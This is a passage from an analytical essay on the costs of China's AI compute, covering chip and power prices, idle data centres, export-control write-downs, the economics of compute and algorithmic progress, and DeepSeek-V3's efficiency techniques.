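Chip prices support a similar ratio. In its Huawei analysis, Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. The Ascend provides about half an H100-equivalent and the B300 about 2.5, so an H100-equivalent costs about $40,000 from Huawei and $16,000 from Nvidia. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the two chips are equally cost-effective, since both provide 0.2 gigabytes per second per dollar.

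Server rents are further evidence that electricity is a minor expense. In November 2026, a server with H100s rented for 96,000 yuan a month in the region around Beijing, according to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). If it ran at its full rated power of 10.2 kilowatts all month, at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about 3,000 yuan, or 3% of the rent. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) reports an analysis by the Chinese magazine *Caijing* that also identifies access to chips as the most critical cost burden.

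American and Chinese restrictions both contribute to the gap in capital cost. American export controls prevent a company such as ByteDance from buying Blackwell chips, but it could buy more H200s if Beijing let them in. At $38,000 per kilowatt, H200s would cost about $55,000 per H100-equivalent. On that rough estimate, export controls account for $23,000 of the $47,000 gap, and China's import restrictions account for the other $24,000. Before December 2025, Washington did not allow H200 sales either, so the whole gap was due to export controls.

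### Why operators complained about power bills

Technology companies seem to have complained to regulators about more than electricity, which may explain why they complained even if electricity is only 4% of the cost. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) quotes the *Financial Times* as saying that they objected to the higher costs of domestic chips in general. A provincial government can lower the price of power, though it can't make Huawei's chips faster.

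Electricity also matters more to some companies than to others. Technology companies rent much of their capacity, and ByteDance rents nearly all of its data-centre space, according to Everlyn and colleagues. A landlord who provides the building, cooling and power doesn't pay for the chips, so electricity is a larger share of its costs. If the building and cooling cost $5,000 per kilowatt and last 15 years, they come to about $330 a year. Electricity costs about $310, nearly half the landlord's bill. For a company that has already bought its chips, electricity is one of the few costs it can still reduce. At a large site like Horinger, halving the price from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 5 would cut the computers' annual electricity bill from about $104 million to $52 million.

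A drawback of the discount is that it lowers the reward for saving electricity. Trivium China describes the same effect as an advantage, because it frees Huawei from engineering problems that Nvidia faces under power limits. That view is reasonable while chips are scarce and power is plentiful, since a company should then use extra electricity if doing so gets more work out of its chips. If power became scarce too, the discount would encourage waste.

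### Data centres without customers

Many Chinese data centres stood idle after the building rush of 2023 and 2024, and trade restrictions were not the main reason. TechSpot, summarising an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that developers announced over 500 projects in those two years and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion) in 2024 (Malay Mail, 2025). Over the 18 months to July 2025, governments and investors cancelled more than 100 projects, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

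Four sources told Reuters that the centres were using about 20% to 30% of their capacity. *China sees glut of AI data centres* (Che, 2024) gives a lower figure, under 5%, but this is for ordinary processors in privately held servers and is weak evidence about AI chips.

Poor planning and local subsidies explain most of the glut. Investors expected the government and state-owned firms to become customers, so they built without checking demand. Provinces competed for projects with tax breaks and low rents, as The Strategist describes, and many of the sites were too far from users for services that need quick responses. TechSpot's *China's AI craze has led to empty data centers* reports that the monthly rent for an H100 server fell from about 180,000 to 75,000 yuan, even though the H100 was among the best chips in China and American rules had made it scarce. If a lack of good chips had caused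 the glut, the rent for H100 servers should have stayed high.

Beijing's preference for domestic hardware added to the waste. Che reports that many government-backed projects received tacit orders to favour Chinese chips, which are harder to combine into large clusters when they come from different makers. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime said that domestic chips worked only with certain models, so companies that wanted to use a foreign model couldn't use government-owned centres. Export controls contributed more indirectly, by leaving operators with a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which Reuters' sources considered an obstacle to Beijing's plan to pool spare capacity in a national cloud.

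Idle chips waste far more money than inefficient ones. Leaving an H100-equivalent idle for a year at Horinger saves $650 of electricity but wastes $15,800 of capital. Beijing wants data centres to use at least 60% of their capacity. A centre that uses 25% pays 2.4 times as much capital for each hour of work as one that uses 60%, which is about as large as the gap between Huawei's chips and Blackwell. A building without servers wastes much less, because servers account for most of a data centre's cost. At $40,000 each, the chips alone would make up about half of the estimated cost of Colossus 2.

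By 2026 the glut had turned into a shortage of good chips. In April, Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that developers and cloud companies were limiting access and raising prices. The rent for H100 servers around Beijing rose by almost half between June and November, from 65,000 to 96,000 yuan. Yet some older capacity still sat idle. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes this to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. According to SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma*, for example, potential buyers of older Huawei servers want to add them to their own clusters but can't easily move the machines out of remote centres.

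Export controls are more to blame for this second problem, since companies with enough advanced chips wouldn't have to ration their services. But in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng of the company Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication gives two causes unrelated to trade: capacity sits idle outside peak hours because operators don't charge less then, and places with cheap power lack customers.

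Some of the idle capacity may become useful later. Sixth Tone compares it to "dark fiber", the optical cable that telecoms companies laid in excess and that later became valuable, and suggests that local start-ups could use the centres cheaply. The comparison works better for buildings and grid connections than for chips. Cable can still be useful after ten years without customers, but a chip left idle for three years has to compete with newer ones that do about twice as much work per unit of electricity.

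### Stockpiles and discarded silicon

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the export restrictions of December 2024, according to Epoch AI. That was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Export controls clearly caused the stockpiling, since firms otherwise have little reason to buy so much memory years ahead.

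Stockpiled memory ties up money and goes out of date. Much of this memory is the older HBM2E type, which does not fit the Ascend 950DT, so Huawei will probably use what is left in more 910Cs. But the buyers may have gained financially, because memory prices have risen sharply since 2024.

Huawei also stockpiled logic dies. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. McGuire also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked memory. At two dies per chip, that would leave around a million dies unused. Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 finished chips in 2025 would leave no such backlog, so it is uncertain how much silicon went unused.

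Manufacturing defects waste silicon in a more permanent way. If defects are spread randomly over a wafer, a simple model gives the yield, meaning the share of dies without a defect:

Y = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. The table compares the 910C's dies with the smaller ones in the Ascend 950 at two assumed defect densities.

| Defects per square centimetre | 665 mm² die (910C) | 400 mm² die (950) |
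|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 30% |

When dies are large, a factory with three times as many defects has to make nearly four times as many dies for each good one. Real losses are smaller, since chipmakers can often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest. SMIC's defect rate is not public. SemiAnalysis assumes lower yields for Chinese factories than for TSMC, Intel or Samsung, but thinks Chinese yields could improve faster than it forecasts.

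American restrictions on lithography machines are a major cause of this waste. SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer, costs more and makes errors more likely. But for now, bad dies probably don't reduce the number of AI chips China makes. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC's advanced production lines could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else. Memory is scarcer, so the most harmful failures happen in packaging, where a mistake can ruin good memory along with the logic dies.

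### Writing the same software again

Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba all design AI chips, and code tuned for one usually needs more work before it runs well on another. Developers elsewhere face the same problem when they move from Nvidia to AMD or Google chips, but they are freer than Chinese developers to decide whether the savings justify the effort.

There is no good estimate of what this engineering work costs. If DeepSeek employed 100 engineers at $100,000 a year each to adapt its software to the 16,000 Ascend chips it reportedly has, the work would cost about $625 per chip per year. That is more than the roughly $460 of electricity each chip uses in a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cost per chip falls as the number of chips grows, so splitting the market among several incompatible domestic chips is especially expensive. Export controls and import restrictions both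 push developers towards these chips, while the number of rival designs results from Chinese industrial policy and ordinary competition.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek has not said how much computing time it lost. A run of 10²⁴ operations, as in the earlier example, would use about $65,000 of electricity on Ascend chips at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would also take 1.2 million chip-hours, worth about $1.7 million at Horinger's capital cost. The engineers' time and the delay to the model probably cost more than either the electricity or the chip time.

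The blame for this failure is hard to assign. Export controls had limited DeepSeek's supply of Nvidia chips, which gave it a reason to look for more capacity elsewhere, but Ascend was not its only option because it could return to Nvidia chips. Pressure to support domestic suppliers may also have contributed. If Huawei's engineers learned from the failure how to fix their software, some of the resources spent were not wasted.

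### Write-downs in the United States

When Washington stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had already agreed to buy. It also could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. AMD (2025) similarly reported about $800 million in inventory and related charges for the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market.

The charges are a better measure of wasted resources than the lost sales are. Companies normally value unsold stock at what it cost them, so a write-down roughly measures the resources that went into products they no longer expect to sell. Lost revenue includes the profit Nvidia would have made from Chinese buyers and the cost of chips it no longer has to make. Not making those chips frees factory capacity for other customers.

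Even the $4.5 billion was not a complete loss. Nvidia had expected to write off $5.5 billion but saved about $1 billion by reusing materials, according to Fortune. It later sold some H20s outside China and recorded a benefit of $180 million. It had little reason to sell the rest at a steep discount, because cheap H20s might have taken customers from its better chips. An expert quoted in Fortune said that nobody would have made the H20 without export controls. The controls therefore had a cost even before the government stopped the chip's sale, because Nvidia had paid to design a deliberately slower chip.

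The US government caused the original charge by abruptly changing its policy after Nvidia had built chips to comply with the previous rules. But the Chinese government helped keep the chips unsold by discouraging purchases. By late October 2025, three months after the US began granting licences again, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under those licences, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing.

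Nvidia's shareholders bore most of the loss, and they could afford it. The charge equalled about a tenth of the company's $44.1 billion revenue for the quarter. Chinese developers who had planned to use the chips were also affected, because they had to wait longer for computing power.

### Protection as an investment

Beijing's defenders can accept all these costs but argue that they are temporary. According to this infant-industry argument, a new industry can't compete at first because it lacks experience, so the government protects it until its costs fall. Economists usually apply two tests. The industry must eventually survive without protection, and its later benefits must exceed the earlier losses, including interest. For example, if protection costs $10 billion a year for five years and the interest rate is 8%, the industry must then produce benefits of about $8.7 billion a year for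 ten years to break even.

The best argument for protecting Huawei is that developers who have to use its Ascend chips help find and fix faults in the software. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia built much of its software advantage this way, and that developers' feedback could also improve Huawei's next chips. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them, so Huawei would learn more slowly without import restrictions. By this argument, the electricity discounts are better designed than construction subsidies, because a data centre gets the discount only on power it uses but would get a construction subsidy even if its servers never ran.

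Protection helps manufacturing much less, because Huawei lacks memory and advanced machines rather than customers. A guaranteed market can help finance new memory factories, but it can't supply the lithography equipment that export controls keep out. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese-made HBM, it would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Huawei's chips are also likely to stay years behind Nvidia's, so the industry is unlikely to pass the first test this decade.

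A better reason for Beijing to pay is insurance. In April 2025, Washington showed that it could cut off a permitted chip without warning. A country that expects this to happen again may rationally support a supplier that would never succeed in open competition. Semafor interprets the policy as a sacrifice of short-term gains for independence. China also has cheap power to support the attempt. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, presents the national grid as a strategic advantage and describes a new cluster of 100,000 domestic chips in Zhengzhou. The cluster could reportedly supply 5% to 10% of China's token demand if it were used only for inference.

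But China can insure itself without turning away H200s while its companies are short of computing power. It could import them while supporting Huawei, though Huawei would then get less feedback from developers. McGuire doubts that Beijing really wants to refuse American chips, and thinks its earlier rejection of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better ones. Beijing later decided to admit limited numbers of H200s, which is consistent with that view, but also with an attempt to balance the needs of its developers against those of its chipmakers.

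### The security case for bearing the cost

Supporters of American export controls see higher Chinese costs as evidence that the policy works. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so America's lead in AI depends on computing power. McGuire estimates that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. On this view, delaying China by at least two to three years is well worth the charges at Nvidia and AMD.

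The United States gives up more than those charges. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, and some of the lost revenue would have paid for research. The current chip shortage reduces this loss, because other customers want the capacity that Chinese buyers would have used. The loss will grow if demand elsewhere weakens, or if Huawei uses its protected market to become a serious competitor abroad.

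Adding up dollar costs can't settle whether the controls are worthwhile, because their benefit is a reduction in military and political risk, which has no market price. But the security case depends on a factual claim, since the controls delay AI capability only if Chinese developers can't make up for the missing chips with better methods.

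## Does algorithmic progress depend on having a lot of compute?

Every year, AI developers find ways to train an equally good model with less compute. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so a shortage may slow this algorithmic progress. The evidence suggests that it does, mostly for methods that yield gains in very large models, but nobody has measured the effect directly. Under plausible assumptions, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would be anywhere from zero to about two years behind in its methods.

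### How researchers measure it

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Loss falls in a regular way as developers use larger models and more data. A scaling law describes the pattern:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers estimate the other constants from many training runs. Compute affects the loss through N and D, because training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

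To measure algorithmic progress, researchers add time to this formula. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, assumed that each parameter and each token of data becomes more useful every year. They replaced N with N × e^(a × t) and D with D × e^(b × t), where t is the number of years since a starting date, and fitted the result to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a fixed loss then halves every

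ln 2 / (a + b) years

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations one year takes 3.7 × 10²³ the next.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen date. Between 2014 and 2023, the physical compute used for training grew about a million-fold. The halving time implies a further 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000 figure because they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

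Most later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that

score = k × ln(compute) + b

where b rises as algorithms improve. Models within one generation of Meta's Llama family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them gave k, which averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Developers could therefore reach the same score with e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less compute each year. This figure is fragile because k varied between the Llama generations, which gave anything from no gain to a 50-fold gain per year.

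In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This includes gains from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 over the period, or about 3.5 a year. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, so it measures how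 little compute followers need to catch up.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 | 2.3 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 3.5 | 1.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI, 2025 | 60 | 7 months |

The last column shows how long a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would have to wait to match the rival's current model, if it learns new methods as quickly as everyone else.

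Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that all these figures could be biased because they come from models that laboratories chose to train. If the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, the estimates count some of the effect of their skill as an effect of compute and understate algorithmic progress. If those laboratories train smaller models because their methods need less compute, the estimates overstate it. According to Epoch AI, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate because of this bias.

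The estimates also count better training data and distillation as algorithmic progress. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The company that trains the small model saves that compute, but somebody has to train the large model first.

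### Ideas or experiments

One view is that algorithmic progress is limited mainly by a shortage of good ideas. Researchers can test an idea on a small model and apply it to a large one later, so on this view a country with plenty of talent loses little when it has fewer chips. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes a public contest that fits this view, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Each record comes from a change in the model's design or training procedure that somebody could test on a single server.

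The opposite view is that laboratories have more ideas than they can test, and that progress is limited by how many large experiments they can run. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Some methods also work only on capable models. For example, training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time.

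AI companies' compute budgets suggest that they value experiments highly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. However, companies may run many experiments because compute is easy to get, and might manage with fewer if it were scarce.

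A production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields, can represent both views. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used one to ask whether AI could speed up AI research without additional chips. Research effort F depends on experimental compute K and research labour L:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

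The weight γ reflects how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing compute with more careful thought and better-chosen experiments. When σ is close to 0, research needs compute and labour in roughly fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding compute achieves almost nothing.

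Suppose that K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, and that a restriction then halves compute.

- Low elasticity, σ = 0.25 (so ρ = −3): F = (0.5 × 0.5⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 4.5^(−1/3) = 0.61
- High elasticity, σ = 2 (so ρ = 0.5): F = (0.5 × 0.5^0.5 + 0.5)² = 0.85² = 0.73

The two results are surprisingly close. The elasticity matters much more for a deep cut, and for whether hiring can help.

| | σ = 0.25 | σ = 2 |
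|---|---|---|
| Research effort left with half the compute | 61% | 73% |
| Research effort left with a tenth of the compute | 13% | 43% |
| Extra researchers needed to make up for halved compute | no number is enough | 67% |

With the low elasticity, halving compute reduces research effort to 61% of its original level, and even unlimited researchers would raise that only to 63%. The result also depends on the weights given to compute and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute therefore has two-thirds of the weight, halving it leaves 56% of the research effort with the low elasticity and 65% with the high one.

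Less research effort doesn't mean slower progress for ever. Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. A laboratory that has fallen behind then still has easier improvements ahead of it, so it eventually progresses as fast as its rival, but from a lower level. If both laboratories' inputs grow at the same pace, the ratio of their algorithmic efficiencies settles at the ratio of their research efforts raised to the power λ/(1 − φ). Cunningham and colleagues put this exponent at about 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year.

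On that basis, a laboratory that had a tenth of its rival's compute and learned nothing from that rival would end up about 23 months behind in its methods if the elasticity is low and 9 months behind if it is high. The real lags should be shorter, because laboratories publish some of their methods and staff move between companies.

### What laboratories' budgets reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how laboratories respond to prices. If a laboratory keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies that

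ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. They collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. With equal weights, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would keep 46% of the research effort.

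Changing one assumption reversed the result. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the ones they plan to release, and those models keep growing. The second version of the formula replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. Although compute became cheaper, each of these experiments became more expensive. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible under the formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution.

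Under the second version, the effect of having a tenth of a rival's compute depends on what a laboratory wants to build. If its models also take a tenth as much compute to train as its rival's, it can run as many near-frontier experiments, and its research effort isn't reduced. If it wants methods that work at its rival's scale, it can run only a tenth as many, and its research effort falls to a tenth of its rival's.

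The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the quantity the second version is about. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its compute for experiments implies that research compute was nine times training compute, not a third of it. Different definitions may explain some of this 27-fold difference. The headcounts also include staff who do no research. All the observations come from laboratories with growing budgets, so they are weak evidence of how researchers would adapt to a sudden shortage.

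Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call those findings inconclusive. Another 2026 paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also finds the evidence mixed and identifies the same crux, which is whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. A laboratory could find out by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress, though this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

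### How much compute known innovations took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper had used. The experiments for the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, used only 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and its inventors trained every model on one machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations because they made existing calculations run faster without changing the result, although testing some of them still required many chips.

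Barnett then asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half used fewer operations than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably have enough hardware for current research.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Export controls limit a laboratory's total stock of chips, not the size of any one experiment, so they limit how many experiments it can run, including the ones that fail. Barnett counts only the experiments reported in successful papers, which leaves out earlier attempts and most later tests on larger models. The study also doesn't measure how much each innovation helped, so the other half may have been more valuable.

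The number of operations used per innovation also grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that used negligible compute. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need about a month to perform that many operations.

Even a restricted Chinese laboratory could run such an experiment, but it could run fewer of them than its rival. With 10,000 H100s for research, it would manage about 120 experiments of this size a year, while a rival with 100,000 would manage about 1,200. If one in a hundred leads to a useful method, the smaller laboratory would find about one a year and the larger one twelve. Screening ideas on small models first would narrow the difference, as long as the results hold at scale. Barnett also expects researchers under a cap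 to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, so past spending may overstate what innovation requires.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Small tests can mislead because some methods save more compute in larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such methods by removing innovations from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

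The researchers then trained models of different sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a lower loss, which takes larger models to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the scale of 2023, they split the gain over the LSTM into three parts:

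| Source of the gain by 2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |

The factors multiply to about 3,400. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may be just 20.

These figures imply that the gain grows about 2.3-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute therefore benefits less from the same published methods. The rival has ten times as much effective compute when both use LSTMs, but about 23 times as much when both use the newer methods, measured in the compute an LSTM would need.

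The finding also changes how to read the annual rates of progress, because compute budgets grew throughout the years studied. Part of the measured progress may come from using a few old inventions at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that get larger every year and all use one extra innovation, which halves the compute needed. Their efficiency seems to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. A laboratory whose compute stops growing can't count on the measured threefold or tenfold annual gains, because some of those gains depend on larger training runs.

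It is less clear whether a small laboratory would fail to discover such methods. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limited compute makes them hard to recognise, but the Transformer is a poor example of this. It was already far ahead of the LSTM in their smallest experiments, and its inventors needed only eight GPUs. The balance between model size and data is a better example. In 2020, researchers recommended making models much larger while adding relatively little data, partly because their experiments were too small. Their rule worked about as well as the correct one at the scale they tested but wasted compute in larger models. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might have kept following it.

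A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature and ran small tests, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, and found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This seems to contradict Barnett's low compute figure for the Transformer, probably because Barnett counted only the original paper, while much of the evidence for the Transformer's value came later, from larger models.

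The estimates for 2023 extrapolate from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ operations to models trained with over 10²², more than 100,000 times as many. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on Transformers. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends is 25% larger or smaller, but the factor of 352 could be far off.

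The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training and experiments on better data. Epoch AI notes that models improved greatly in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do. If data now drives most progress, a chip shortage may matter less than Gundlach and colleagues' figures suggest, though generating and testing data also takes compute.

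Mertens and colleagues compared the performance of finished models and found that compute mattered most at the frontier, where it explained 80–90% of the best models' performance on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Across all the models, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute and equally good methods would score about 51% if its rival scored 70%.

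Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, a larger difference than the tenfold gap between the two laboratories. A company with few chips can thus build a good small model without being able to match the best large ones. The study doesn't measure how much compute went into research, so it can't show whether a shortage slows the discovery of new methods.

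### When AI agents do the research

Research labour increasingly depends on chips, because AI agents are taking over parts of the research and they run on inference compute. The production function doesn't account for this. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They found no public data on what share of research spending this represents, and assume it is still small.

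If agents replace human researchers, a shortage of chips reduces research labor as well as compute. In the high-elasticity example, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute kept 43% of its rival's research effort because it had just as many researchers. If agents do half of the researchers' work and the laboratory can run only a tenth as many agents, its effort falls to 28%. If agents do all of the work, its effort falls to 10% whatever the elasticity, because its labor and compute are both a tenth of the rival's. Its eventual lag in methods would then be about 25 months instead of 9. China's supply of skilled researchers, which makes up for scarce chips if σ is high, would lose much of its value.

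Better algorithms can offset part of a chip shortage by letting the same chips run more agents, or more capable ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both effects. It treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only humans can do limit the gains from automating the rest. As long as such tasks remain, a laboratory with good human researchers keeps some of its advantage. But the model leaves out limits on experimental and training compute, so it can't show how much extra agents would help a laboratory that has too few chips to test their ideas.

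Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns, because many of them would pursue the same ideas and somebody has to divide the work and combine the results. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report which argues that this could limit progress even with millions of automated researchers. In the formula, diminishing returns of this kind correspond to a λ below 1. If λ were 0.5, a rival with ten times as much compute for both agents and experiments would at first improve its algorithms only about three times as fast.

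## Has scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient?

Chinese developers publish some of the world's most efficient large AI models, and the chips available to them influenced parts of the design. But most of the savings come from methods that would improve efficiency on any hardware, and no study has separated the effect of scarcity from the effects of talent, open publication and competition.

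The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, a language model from December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, the export version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports performance comparable to that of leading American models and a training cost of $5.6 million.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saves compute, memory and communication

**Mixture of experts.** An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. Most layers of V3 instead contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert handles every token. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. By the usual formula, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model of the same size would have needed 18 times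 as many, though it would probably also have been a better model. A fairer comparison is with dense models that V3 equals or beats. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts training at about 250 billion operations per token for V3, 394 billion for Alibaba's Qwen 72B and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 405B.

**Compressed attention memory.** While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text, and the chip has to read it for each new token. V3 stores only one short vector per token in each layer and reconstructs the rest when needed. Its cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 405B. On a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, a 100,000-token conversation therefore fills 7 gigabytes instead of 52. *Serving Large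 Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that this method shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%.

Training with 8-bit numbers saves time and memory, but rounding errors can spoil a training run. DeepSeek gives each small group of numbers its own scale, so that one unusually large value doesn't push numbers in other groups towards zero. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up products of 8-bit numbers, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. In trials on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

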